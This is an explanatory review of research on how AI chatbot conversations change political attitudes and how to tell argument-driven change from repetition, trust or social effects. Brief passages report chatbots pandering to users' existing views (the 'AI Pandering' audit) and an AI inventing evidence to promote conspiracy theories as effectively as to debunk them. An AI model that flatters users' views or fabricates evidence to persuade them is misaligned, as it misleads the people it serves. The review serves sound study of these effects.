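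Sheen's thesis illustrates how easily a follow-up can appear to favour one cause. In the first of two studies, 632 Americans gave their view on legalising the sale of kidneys. Some discussed it with GPT-3.5, which appealed to overall benefit, moral duty or emotion, or told a story. A control group wrote a paragraph about their own position. After seven weeks, only the story group differed significantly from its starting point, and Sheen concludes that only narrative arguments remained effective.

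The data do not support a difference between the styles. After seven weeks, the story's effect was 0.22 standard deviations (p = 0.045), compared with 0.19 for the argument from overall benefit (p = 0.08), and the groups did not differ significantly in how much they had changed (p = 0.77). The four AI groups together did not differ reliably from the control group after seven weeks or after eighteen, when only 350 people remained. If the stories' effects had lasted longer than those of the explicit arguments, that would have been hard for the theory to explain, but the study can't show whether they did.

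### How fast repetition fades

The effect of repetition can also outlast the session. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, had British adults sort 64 obscure trivia statements by topic. The participants then rated the truth of some of these statements, along with new ones, immediately, a day later, a week later and a month later. Each sorted statement appeared in only one of the four tests, so an earlier test could not refresh participants' memory of it. The analysis included 567 people.

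On a scale from 1 to 7, repeated statements scored 0.68 points higher than new ones immediately, 0.39 after a day, 0.27 after a week and 0.14 after a month. The difference after a month was about a fifth of the original, came from a single earlier reading and was still statistically significant. Ratings of new statements hardly changed over the month, so the gap shrank because ratings of repeated statements fell.

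Earlier research had found little sign of decay. A 2010 meta-analysis, which Henderson and colleagues discuss, estimated the effect at 0.48 standard deviations both on same-day tests and on tests more than a week later. But it mostly compared different studies with different materials, which could hide a decline. Henderson and colleagues' design is better suited to detecting one because the same people took all four tests.

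One theory predicts that the effect of exposure should grow over time, because people may forget where they met a statement but still find it familiar, and then credit it to a better source than a psychology experiment. Henderson and colleagues found the reverse with trivia. But a chatbot user fits the theory's description if she remembers that "charges cut traffic" and forgets that she heard it from an AI instructed to argue for the charge.

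At one month, the trivia effect had kept 21% of its size and the effect of the AI conversations 36% to 42%, which appears to support the inference. With R at 39% and rₑ at 21%, the formula implies that arguments would account for 23% of the AI's effect if argument-driven change lasted perfectly, and 62% if it kept half its size. Both figures are highly uncertain, because a rating of an unfamiliar fact about polo or galaxies may fade at a different rate from a political attitude. People who hear a claim repeatedly in a conversation may also keep the effect longer than people who read a statement once. Sheen cites a 1979 experiment by Cacioppo and Petty as evidence that repeated exposure makes persuasion more durable.

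### Forgetting, rejecting and hearing it again

An effect can shrink even when the persuaded people keep most of their new view. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, studied 375 adults who believed a myth about psychology, such as that people use only 10% of their brains. Some discussed the myth with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some read a textbook-style passage about it, and some had a neutral chat with the AI. These are the average belief ratings, from 0 to 100, of the people who completed every survey:

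| | Before | Straight after | After 10 days | After 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue about the myth | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Neutral chat | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

The gap between the AI dialogue and the neutral chat fell from 33 points to 18 in two months, but only 5 points of that decline came from belief rising after the AI dialogue. The other 10 came from the neutral group, whose members grew more doubtful without being told anything about the myth. Some of this was probably regression to the mean, because the researchers had selected each person's strongest misconception. Answering the same survey repeatedly may also have made people think again or look up the answer.

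The AI's lead over the textbook was reliable after ten days (12.2 points) but not after two months (8.1 points, −1.1 to 17.3). Corbett and Tangen suggested that fluency might explain this. A conversation makes a correction easy to take in, so it may persuade strongly at first and then fade as the old myth returns. The averages give this explanation little support. Between the rating straight after the session and the one two months later, belief in the myth rose by 4.8 points in the AI group and 4.3 in the textbook group, so the AI's lead became less certain but shrank by only 0.5 points.

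People can drift back to their old attitudes for different reasons. One participant in the charge study may have found the traffic figures convincing and then forgotten them. Another may remember the figures but have rejected them after reading that the city also opened a metro line. Both return to their old ratings, but the second has weighed evidence twice, so his return is a better sign of reasoning than a lasting change would have been.

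Researchers could separate forgetting from rejection by reminding some participants of the AI's main reason just before the follow-up rating. Support should recover among people who forgot the reason and stay low among those who rejected it. Because the reminder also repeats the message, another group should read only the conclusion that the charge is a good idea. If both reminders raise support equally, familiarity alone could explain the increase.

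Between the chat and the follow-up, participants may also hear the charge debated in their city. Someone moved by repetition may keep her new attitude for years if she hears the same slogan every week, while someone moved by evidence may lose hers in a month if nobody mentions that evidence again. If local news persuades the gardening group too, the treatment effect will shrink even though nobody has gone back to an old opinion. People who use a chatbot every day could renew either kind of change whenever they raise the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues propose studying whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. They consider this important because so little of the effect of a single conversation remained after ten months.

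### Recalling the reason and applying it elsewhere

Since attitude change can last for many reasons, researchers can instead look for traces of the argument, such as whether people can restate it. Sheen tried a version of this in a second study. GPT-4o discussed kidney sales or free trade with Americans and cited what Democrats or Republicans thought. A week later, participants wrote down a specific argument from the conversation, and researchers scored how well they remembered it.

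Accurate recall had no relation to attitude change among the roughly 450 people who had talked with the AI (r = −0.01). With that many people, a true correlation stronger than about 0.1 in either direction is unlikely. People who said they remembered the conversation more vividly changed their attitudes slightly more (r = 0.12), but vividness explains only about 1% of the variation, and people may remember a conversation more vividly because it changed their minds. The AI's advantage over the control group was also no longer significant by the follow-up, so there was little lasting change for recall to predict.

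A null result for recall is weak evidence against reasoning, because people often form a judgement from evidence and keep it after forgetting the details, as someone may know that a restaurant is bad without remembering the meal. Successful recall can also mislead, because a participant can repeat a slogan that she never weighed. Sheen also asked directly for an argument from the earlier conversation, which tests memory of the event. A better question for the charge study would be "Why do you hold this view?", with no mention of the AI. If 30% of the persuasive group and 10% of the gardening group then gave cleaner air as a reason, the persuasive chat would have added that reason to 20% of people's explanations. The result would not show whether the chat changed their attitudes or only gave them something to say.

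Transfer to related issues is better evidence of argument-driven change than persistence is. A person who has understood why a congestion charge reduces traffic should also be more favorable to higher parking fees at busy hours, even if the AI never mentioned parking. Researchers have measured several kinds of transfer after AI conversations, with mixed results. According to Corbett and Tangen, Costello's 2024 AI dialogues with conspiracy believers had effects that lasted two months and also made people less ready to believe other conspiracy theories. Corbett and Tangen expected the same for psychology myths, but belief in the myths that the AI had not discussed did not change reliably more than in the other groups.

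They suggest that conspiracy theories hang together as a worldview, while psychology myths are separate mistakes. If so, the absence of transfer is weak evidence about how people gave up the one myth they discussed. Learning that brain scans show activity everywhere gives people good reason to drop the myth that we use only 10% of our brains, but it has no bearing on whether liars give themselves away by their body language. Argyle and colleagues found a different kind of transfer, in which their AI messages also raised support for candidates who held the view the AI had argued for. The new attitude would have this effect whether argument or exposure produced it, so the result can't distinguish the two causes.

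Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested whether discussing news with an AI teaches people to judge it on their own. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with GPT-4o, and immediately afterwards judged new items alone. Accuracy on the discussed items rose by about 21 percentage points. Accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and nearly all of the decline came from people mistaking fake items for real ones.

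The AI may not have caused the decline. The study had no group that judged news without the AI, so boredom or harder items could have contributed. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by less, and that drop was statistically uncertain (6.8 points, −15.3 to 1.7). Still, Rani and colleagues found no sign of improvement. Participants who changed their minds about a picture had usually done so because the AI gave them evidence about it, but most of that evidence would have been useless for judging the next picture.

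A transfer test for the charge should therefore use two new issues, peak-hour parking fees and cycle lanes. Both appeal to people who like green transport policies, but the AI's main reason, that people travel at other times when busy periods cost more, would support only the parking fees. If the chat raises support for the parking fees by 2 points and for cycle lanes by none, participants have probably applied the reason. If it raises both by 1 point, they may have come to like green policies or the AI's politics more.

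### Counter-arguments and withdrawn evidence

Petty and Cacioppo's theory also predicts that attitudes formed through careful thought resist opposing arguments. Hackenburg, Sheen, and Corbett and Tangen didn't test this prediction, because they presented no opposing case before asking participants to rate the issues again.

Resistance needs a careful test because a person who weighs reasons should sometimes give way. Suppose that a month after the chat, when its effect on support is still 6 points, some participants read a weak argument against the charge and others a strong one. The remaining effect might depend on what holds the new attitude in place:

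| What supports the attitude | After a weak counter-argument | After a strong counter-argument |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons the person has weighed | 5 | 2 |
| Loyalty to the AI | 5 | 5 |
| Familiarity with the claims | 2 | 2 |

Using only the weak argument would make loyalty look like reasoning, and using only the strong one would make reasoning look like familiarity. The informative result is the difference between responses to the two arguments, as in the older experiments with strong and weak messages. The gardening group has to read the same counter-arguments because they will lower its support too.

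Withdrawing the evidence is a more direct test. Researchers would tell some participants that the figure the AI gave for the fall in traffic was wrong. If the attitude depends on that figure, support should drop. Support could also drop because participants trust the AI less after hearing that it made a mistake, so researchers would tell a second group about an equally large error in a fact irrelevant to the charge, such as the age of the city's cathedral. If support falls by 2.5 points in the first group and by 1 point in the second, about 1.5 points of support depended on the traffic figure as a reason.

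Someone whose attitude does not drop after a retraction may still have reasoned. Rani and colleagues review decades of research on the continued influence effect, in which false claims still influence people's conclusions after an explicit retraction. People let go of a false claim more easily when they receive another explanation to replace it. A retraction in the charge study would therefore work better if it explained what had really reduced the traffic, such as the new metro line.

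The test also becomes less sensitive as the AI makes more claims. Hackenburg's unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, and a participant who weighed them all would have little reason to change her view if one were withdrawn. Researchers could withdraw the whole set, or limit the AI to two or three claims. They would also have to withdraw claims early, because a participant who has forgotten the traffic figure can't work out how much to reduce her support.

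## Which causes can be measured in a whole population

Reminders, retractions and counter-arguments work in an experiment because researchers know who talked with an AI and what it said. Most people who use AI systems talk about whatever they like, and nobody asks for their opinions before and after a conversation.

Suppose a national survey asks 25,000 adults each year to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agree that cutting traffic matters more than drivers' convenience. Between 2025 and 2026, the average rises from 50 to 54 among regular AI users and from 50 to 51 among everyone else. Regular users seem to have moved 3 points further.

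Perhaps none of them changed their minds. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*, the share of people worldwide who use chatbots for news every week rose from 7% to 10% in the latest Reuters Institute survey. If the number of regular users in the invented survey grew at the same rate, three in ten of those counted in 2026 are newcomers. If the newcomers already averaged 63 before they used an AI, the average for all regular users would be 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 63 ≈ 54, even if nobody's views had changed.

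Comparing users with non-users in a single year has the same weakness. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) used a Pew Research Center survey to relate Americans' use of generative AI to their views of AI. Its analysis is explicitly non-causal, because one survey can't show whether AI use shapes attitudes or attitudes lead to AI use. Interviewing the same people every year, in a panel, removes the problem of newcomers. But it doesn't rule out a common cause. For example, someone who starts to worry about air pollution may change her view of traffic and also begin asking an AI about it.

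Even if researchers proved that AI use caused the extra 3 points, they would not know whether people had responded to arguments or to something else. To find out, they would also need data on each possible cause.

### What to measure for each cause

| Cause | What researchers could measure | What it could show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Knowledge questions, and people's own explanations of their views | Users know and cite facts that AI systems give | Well-informed people may use AI more, or may have met the same facts elsewhere |
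| Repetition | Records of use, and the spread of phrases typical of AI | Change grows with the number of times people met a claim | The claims an AI repeats most may also be the best supported |
| Social proof | Estimates of how many other people agree | Users overestimate support for a view and move towards it | People assume that others share their views |
| Beliefs about the AI | Ratings of its accuracy and neutrality | People who trusted the AI beforehand change most | People may trust an AI because it agrees with them |
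| Attachment | Scales for closeness and separation distress | Attached people change more than others who use the AI equally | Loneliness may increase both attachment and use |

**Reasons.** *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) measured knowledge and attitudes in the same people. In the main trial, 1,147 UK residents researched two of four political topics using either a chatbot or internet search, and rated true and false statements about all four topics before and after. Their research raised belief in the true statements, lowered belief in the false ones, and moved them towards progressive positions. Each change was similar in size for the two tools. Internet search offers no conversation partner to like or please, so the result gives little reason to credit the attitude change to rapport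 with the chatbot, although similar changes can have different causes.

In the traffic survey, researchers could ask about facts that AI systems often mention and newspapers rarely do. An error that only one AI makes would be an even better marker. If a chatbot regularly says that another city's charge cut traffic by 40% when the true figure is 20%, and its users answer "40%" far more often than other people, they probably got the figure from the chatbot. This wouldn't show that the figure changed their attitudes, because nobody randomised who learned it.

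Researchers can also ask people why they hold a view, but some participants may have an AI write the answer, which would then contain the AI's reasons whether or not the participant shares them. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) linked people's ChatGPT histories to their records on Prolific, a paid research platform. Such submissions were rare, so they probably have little effect on survey averages. But they all come from AI users, whose reasons matter most here. People who answer surveys this way may also be less willing to share their histories, in which case the study would underestimate the problem.

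Records of use can show how often a person talked with an AI about traffic, but they can't isolate the effect of repetition, because longer use also brings more arguments. To separate the two, researchers could compare claims that the AI makes in nearly every answer about congestion charges with claims it makes only occasionally. If users rate the frequent claims as much truer than non-users do, and the occasional ones as only slightly truer, repetition may be responsible. An AI may repeat a claim because the evidence for it is strong, so researchers would have to choose frequent and occasional claims with equally good support.

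The spread of AI-typical wording is another possible sign of exposure. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) studied 1.5 million petitions on Change.org, which added an AI writing tool in 2023. Before then, the most common verbs in petition titles were short ones such as "stop" and "let". Afterwards, "implement" and "establish" became much more common. But the researchers estimate that the tool wrote more than half of the petitions by people with full access to it, so the new verbs mostly show what the tool wrote. To find out whether people had absorbed the AI's language, researchers would need speech, or writing done without an AI, and even that would not show whether people's opinions had changed.

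Researchers can measure social proof by asking people what share of others support a policy and comparing their guesses with the actual share in the same survey. If 52% of residents support a charge, AI users guess 64% and non-users guess 55%, then users overestimate support by 12 points and non-users by 3. This would suggest that AI use makes the charge seem more popular than it is, but users may also guess high because they like the charge themselves.

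Two experiments have asked questions of this type. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), American Democrats and Republicans talked with a chatbot that claimed to belong to their own party or the other one and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers measured people's own positions separately from how polarised they thought the issues were. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an experiment on the ranking of social media posts, researchers placed questions in people's feeds, including one about how an average supporter of the other party would feel about using political violence. They found no significant effects on the answers, possibly because few people responded. Questions in a chat window could also get few responses.

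**Beliefs about the AI.** Luettgau and colleagues also surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 general election. Of those who had used chatbots for political information, 87% found them accurate and 62% found them politically neutral. These ratings could be a result of people's attitudes if they trust an AI because it agrees with them. A panel survey could help by measuring trust in one year and attitude change over the next.

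Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, warn that most persuasion experiments do not measure in advance how people see the AI, so researchers may credit arguments with an effect that depended on trust. They also reread transcripts from Costello and colleagues' study, in which an AI talked with conspiracy believers, and found that some people resisted the AI because it seemed naive, for example because it seemed to trust whatever was written down. A survey that asks only whether an AI is knowledgeable would miss this, because someone may think that an AI has read everything and believes all of it.

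**Attachment.** In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI researchers offered users an 11-question pop-up survey, mainly about whether ChatGPT felt more like a tool or a companion, and linked the answers to automated labels of the same people's conversations. If they had also asked a question about a value, twice, they could have compared attitude change in attached and unattached people who used ChatGPT equally. That comparison would miss any effect attachment has by making people use ChatGPT for longer.

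### Surveys, chat logs and rollouts

Repeated surveys can represent a whole country, but their results depend on what people remember and how researchers word the questions. In Luettgau and colleagues' survey, 9% of respondents named AI chatbots among their sources of political information, but in answer to another question, 13% (32% of chatbot users) said they had used one to research current affairs or political issues. They split almost evenly on whether it had influenced their perspective. Like other self-reports about changes of mind, these answers are weak evidence.

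Chat logs record details that people forget. Users can download their ChatGPT history and donate it to researchers, who can see which claims the AI made, how often it made them, and whether it appealed to a majority. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), participants used their right under European data protection law to obtain a copy of their data. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan exported their complete histories, and a program on their own computers removed names and email addresses before the upload. By combining such logs with a panel, researchers could compare each person's change in attitude with the arguments and repetition in that person's conversations.

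People who donate their logs may differ from those who don't. In a study that linked ChatGPT histories to Prolific records, 767 of 2,884 eligible people donated their histories, and the final analysis used 425, about 15% of those eligible. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Character.AI users who donated their conversations had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves, were more often single and had lower well-being than those who refused. The researchers adjusted their results for these differences, but they could only adjust for traits they had measured. If AI use moved donors by 3 points and everyone else by 1, and 15% of people donated, the true average would be 1.3, less than half the estimate from donors alone.

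Researchers can also misread the direction of influence from logs. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT and Grok that used AI-simulated users with different political personas, reports that the chatbot moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60% to 90% of the conversations. People who favour a congestion charge may therefore get more arguments for it. A panel study with donated logs would find that people whose AI argued for the charge supported it more, even if the AI had influenced nobody. Researchers would have to measure how attitudes changed after the conversation, and allow for people who were already moving in that direction.

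Researchers can use large public collections of conversations without recruiting donors, but these collections contain few opinions. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed users' messages in 4.30 million conversations from three datasets. In WildChat, the largest, 3.3% of conversations included political content, and users stated a position in only 8.2% of those. That leaves about 8,600 of 3.2 million conversations, and researchers could observe a change only if the same person stated a position twice. Most political messages asked for information or for help with a text. Zu warns against treating the logs as ready-made data on attitudes.

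Zu also found that American users expressed more opinions, and more extreme ones, after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, while users elsewhere did not. The AI did not cause this change, so anyone who sees opinions harden in chat logs needs to check whether that week's news could explain it.

Developers hold the records of everyone who uses their systems, including people who would never donate them. Their published analyses mostly count tasks. Zu cites an OpenAI study that classified 49% of ChatGPT messages as asking, 40% as doing and 11% as expressing. Developers could also survey a random sample of users twice and publish only averages, which would protect privacy better than giving researchers complete transcripts. Wardle and colleagues warn that large collections of transcripts contain personal disclosures. But outsiders could not check the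 developers' figures without access to the same records, and users can ignore a survey just as they can refuse to donate.

Researchers can use a staggered rollout to get a comparison group without recruiting one. Change.org made its writing tool fully available in the United States, Great Britain and Canada eleven weeks earlier than in Australia. Corpus and colleagues compared how petitions changed in those three countries with how they changed in Australia, a method called difference-in-differences. With access to the tool, the typical petition was about 54 words longer and petitions became more similar to one another, but they were no more likely to collect signatures or comments.

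The same method could work for attitudes. If support for congestion charges rose from 50 to 53 in countries with a new AI tool and from 50 to 51 in a country without it, the tool's estimated effect would be 2 points. This assumes that all the countries would otherwise have changed equally. A political event in one of them could break the assumption. During the eleven weeks in 2023, for example, Australians voted in a referendum on an Indigenous advisory body to parliament. The referendum probably had little effect on the length of petitions, but it could easily have shifted political attitudes. A ban on an AI system would give the same comparison in reverse, but it would also lead the people who valued the system most to look for ways around the ban.

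Randomised encouragement, such as offering a free subscription to a random half of a panel, avoids the need to assume that countries change in parallel. The measurements could resemble those in *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), which assigned people creators to follow and planned surveys in August 2024, around the US election and in January 2025. The study measured political attitudes and recall of the creators' content, and offered people $5 for their viewing histories. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a six-month experiment with AI chatbots, argues that nobody has yet adequately tested how everyday AI use affects political attitudes over several months.

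Few of the studies that used population data measured political or moral attitudes:

| Study | Evidence | What it measured about people's views |
|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Survey after an election | Whether people felt that a chatbot had influenced them |
| Zu | Public conversation logs | Positions that users happened to state |
| *The Rise of AI Companions* | Survey with donated logs | Well-being |
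| *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* | Developer's records with a survey | Views of ChatGPT |
| Corpus and colleagues | Staggered rollout | None |
| *How social media creators shape mass politics* | Assigned exposure over five months | Political attitudes, but the exposure was to influencers |

Even a successful encouragement experiment would mainly show that AI use had changed attitudes, because a free subscription increases several possible causes at once. To separate these causes, researchers would have to randomise which version of the AI each person received, such as one that repeats its claims less often. In practice, only developers could do this for millions of users.

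### Uptake and the cost of a persuaded voter

An AI's effect on a population also depends on uptake, the share of people offered an AI conversation who take part. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments measure only the second, because they pay people to take part.

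In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, 5,198 Americans chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched an unrelated video. Claude and the teacher both argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points five weeks later.

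To find out what it costs to start such conversations, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot. An advertisement without payment cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. A second one offered $1 for taking part and produced 102. The researchers divided the cost of a conversation by the 5-point lasting effect to get the cost of one persuaded voter:

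| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a paid Meta advertisement | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The apparent advantage of chatbots depends on how much the researchers discounted each effect. They asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%. At 14%, the video's effect would be 0.7 points, and persuading one voter would cost about $7. The researchers did not discount the chatbot's effect, although they noticed that people on Prolific were more willing to engage with the chatbot than people who came through Meta. If only 14% of the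 chatbot's effect remained, persuading one voter with it would cost between $340 and $530.

Chen and colleagues' paid advertisement reached 8,253 people, of whom 102 (1.2%) wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two. Some accounts say that only 73 of 8,000 people agreed to discuss politics with an AI, but the people who didn't write may not have refused, since many may have scrolled past without reading the offer. These rates describe the response to one advertisement by a university, and are weak evidence of how many people would discuss politics with a chatbot they already use.

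At a rate of 73 conversations per 8,253 people shown the advertisement, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, by the researchers' estimate, 57,000 votes, or 0.04 points averaged over everyone who saw it. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would double the votes, while raising uptake to 10% would multiply them by about eleven. Simon likewise calls persuasiveness the easy part and getting people's attention the difficult one.

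Newer models persuade more. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two further experiments with 19,145 participants. On college fees for immigrants, four models raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. In the earlier study, chatbots had done no better than videos. An instruction to rely on information raised or barely changed the persuasiveness of three models, but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. Because the same instruction can have opposite effects on different models, an estimate for a whole population would have to account for which AI systems people use.

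Uptake is less of an obstacle when people encounter political content without seeking a debate. *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Yale University's summary of a study of AI-written answers about historical events, reports that the answers shifted opinions even though nobody had designed them to persuade. If this is right, the relevant figure is the share of people who ask chatbots about public affairs at all, which was already around one in ten in the UK in 2024. Records that count only political debates would miss most of this exposure.

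### How many people a study needs

Low uptake also makes an effect harder to measure. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a study with two equal groups needs roughly

people per group = 16 × variance / effect²

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the variance is 625, so detecting a 1-point effect requires 16 × 625 / 1² = 10,000 people in each group.

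If researchers offer AI conversations to a random half of the population, the average effect of the offer is the effect of a conversation multiplied by uptake. About ten months after Hackenburg and colleagues' AI conversations, an effect of 1.9 points remained. With an effect of that size, the average effect of the offer would be 0.19 points at 10% uptake and 0.019 at 1%. Halving uptake quadruples the number of people needed to detect the effect, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the average effect.

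| Effect of a conversation | Uptake | Average effect | People per group | People per group with a baseline measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 100% | 1 | 10,000 | 3,600 |
| 1.9 points | 100% | 1.9 | 2,800 | 1,000 |
| 1.9 points | 10% | 0.19 | 277,000 | 100,000 |
| 1.9 points | 1% | 0.019 | 28 million | 10 million |

At 1% uptake, two groups of 28 million would take in roughly the entire adult population of the United Kingdom.

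The last column assumes that researchers also asked about the attitude before offering the conversation. Much of the variation in the final answers comes from people's different starting positions, and researchers can use the earlier answers to remove it. If the two answers correlate at r, the share of the variance that remains is 1 − r². At r = 0.8 that is 0.36, so the study needs 64% fewer people. The reduction is smaller when opinions are less stable. Over a year or more, the correlation might fall to 0.6, and the study would then need only 36% fewer people.

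Researchers can cut the number of invitations much further by assigning the topic after people agree to talk. They could invite everyone to chat with an AI, without mentioning a subject, and randomly give those who accept either the persuasive chat or the gardening chat. Uptake within the experiment is then 100%, so 2,800 people per group are enough. At 10% uptake, they would need to invite about 55,000 people, compared with 554,000 if they randomised the invitations. But this design measures the effect only on people who accept the invitation, and it can't show what happens when people choose the subject themselves, as they do at home.

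Comparing two causes takes many more people than detecting one effect. Suppose that removing the AI's evidence reduces its lasting effect on people who talk with it from 1.9 points to 0.95. If researchers randomise offers and 10% of people accept, they would need about 1.1 million people per group to detect this reduction, or 400,000 with a baseline measure. Suppose that removing repetition instead reduces the effect by 0.55 points. To show that evidence matters more than repetition, researchers have to detect the 0.4-point difference between the two reductions, which becomes 0.04 points at 10% uptake. This takes 6.25 million people per group, or 2.25 million with a baseline measure.

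National surveys are much smaller. In the invented traffic survey, about 1,750 of the 25,000 people were regular AI users in the first year and 2,500 in the second, so the margin of error on the 4-point rise among these users is about 1.5 points. In a survey of 2,500 people, it would be almost 5 points, and the rise could easily be due to chance. Even the larger survey would have difficulty detecting a cause that accounted for a quarter of the rise.

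### Why individual effects may not add up

Multiplying the effect of a conversation by uptake gives the change in a population only if the people who talk with an AI affect nobody else, but they talk to friends, post online and vote. Zu describes an older theory of mass communication, the two-step flow, in which newspapers and radio reached most people through opinion leaders who passed on what they had learned. According to The Decoder, young people who follow the news closely are the leading users of chatbots for news, and they may be the people whose friends ask them about politics.

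A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let u be uptake, e the effect of a conversation, and s the share of the population's average change that each person picks up from others. A person who talked with the AI moves by e plus s times the average change, and everyone else moves by s times the average change. The average change is then

average change = u × e / (1 − s)

With u at 10% and e at 1.9, the average change is 0.19 points if people don't influence one another, 0.24 if s is 0.2, and 0.38 if s is 0.5. If people react against persuaded friends' views, s is negative and the average change is smaller. In an experiment comparing people who talked with the AI with people who didn't, the difference is 1.9 points whatever the value of s, because both groups pick up the same amount from others. To measure s, researchers would have to randomise whole towns, offering conversations in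 some and not in others, and compare the towns' averages. Such a study needs many towns, since people in the same town share the same news and roads.

An attitude change can have one cause in the person who talked with the AI and another in someone she tells about it. Someone may come to support the charge because the AI repeated a slogan thirty times, and then look for good reasons to give her neighbour. If he weighs those reasons and is persuaded, his change is argument-driven, although hers was exposure-driven. The reverse could happen if the AI persuaded her with excellent evidence and her neighbour came to support the charge only because he wants to agree with her. Researchers who know what caused the change in AI users therefore still don't know what caused it in the population.

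When an AI moves people's opinions in opposite directions, large individual changes can cancel out in the population average. In their second experiment, Chen, Kalla and Le had the AI argue against whatever view each participant already held. Suppose half of a population rates the charge at 75 and the other half at 25, and an AI moves everyone 8 points towards the other side. The ratings become 67 and 33, but the average stays at 50. If chatbots instead pander to their users, as *AI Pandering* suggests they often do, people might move 8 points the other way, to 83 and 17, and the average would again be 50. A survey should therefore report the spread of opinions as well as the average. In this example, the spread narrows from 25 points to 17 in the first case and widens to 33 in the second.

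Rival campaigns could also send opposing AIs to the same people. If people respond to repetition or apparent consensus, two equally active AIs should roughly cancel each other out, and a more active one should win. If people respond to reasons, the side with the better case should gain even when both are equally active. Comparing many issues on which the two sides differ in activity and strength of evidence could therefore help distinguish the causes in population data. But in Costello and colleagues' experiments, an AI that was free to invent evidence was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. If both campaigns can make up convincing facts, opinion may not change even if people weigh every argument they hear.
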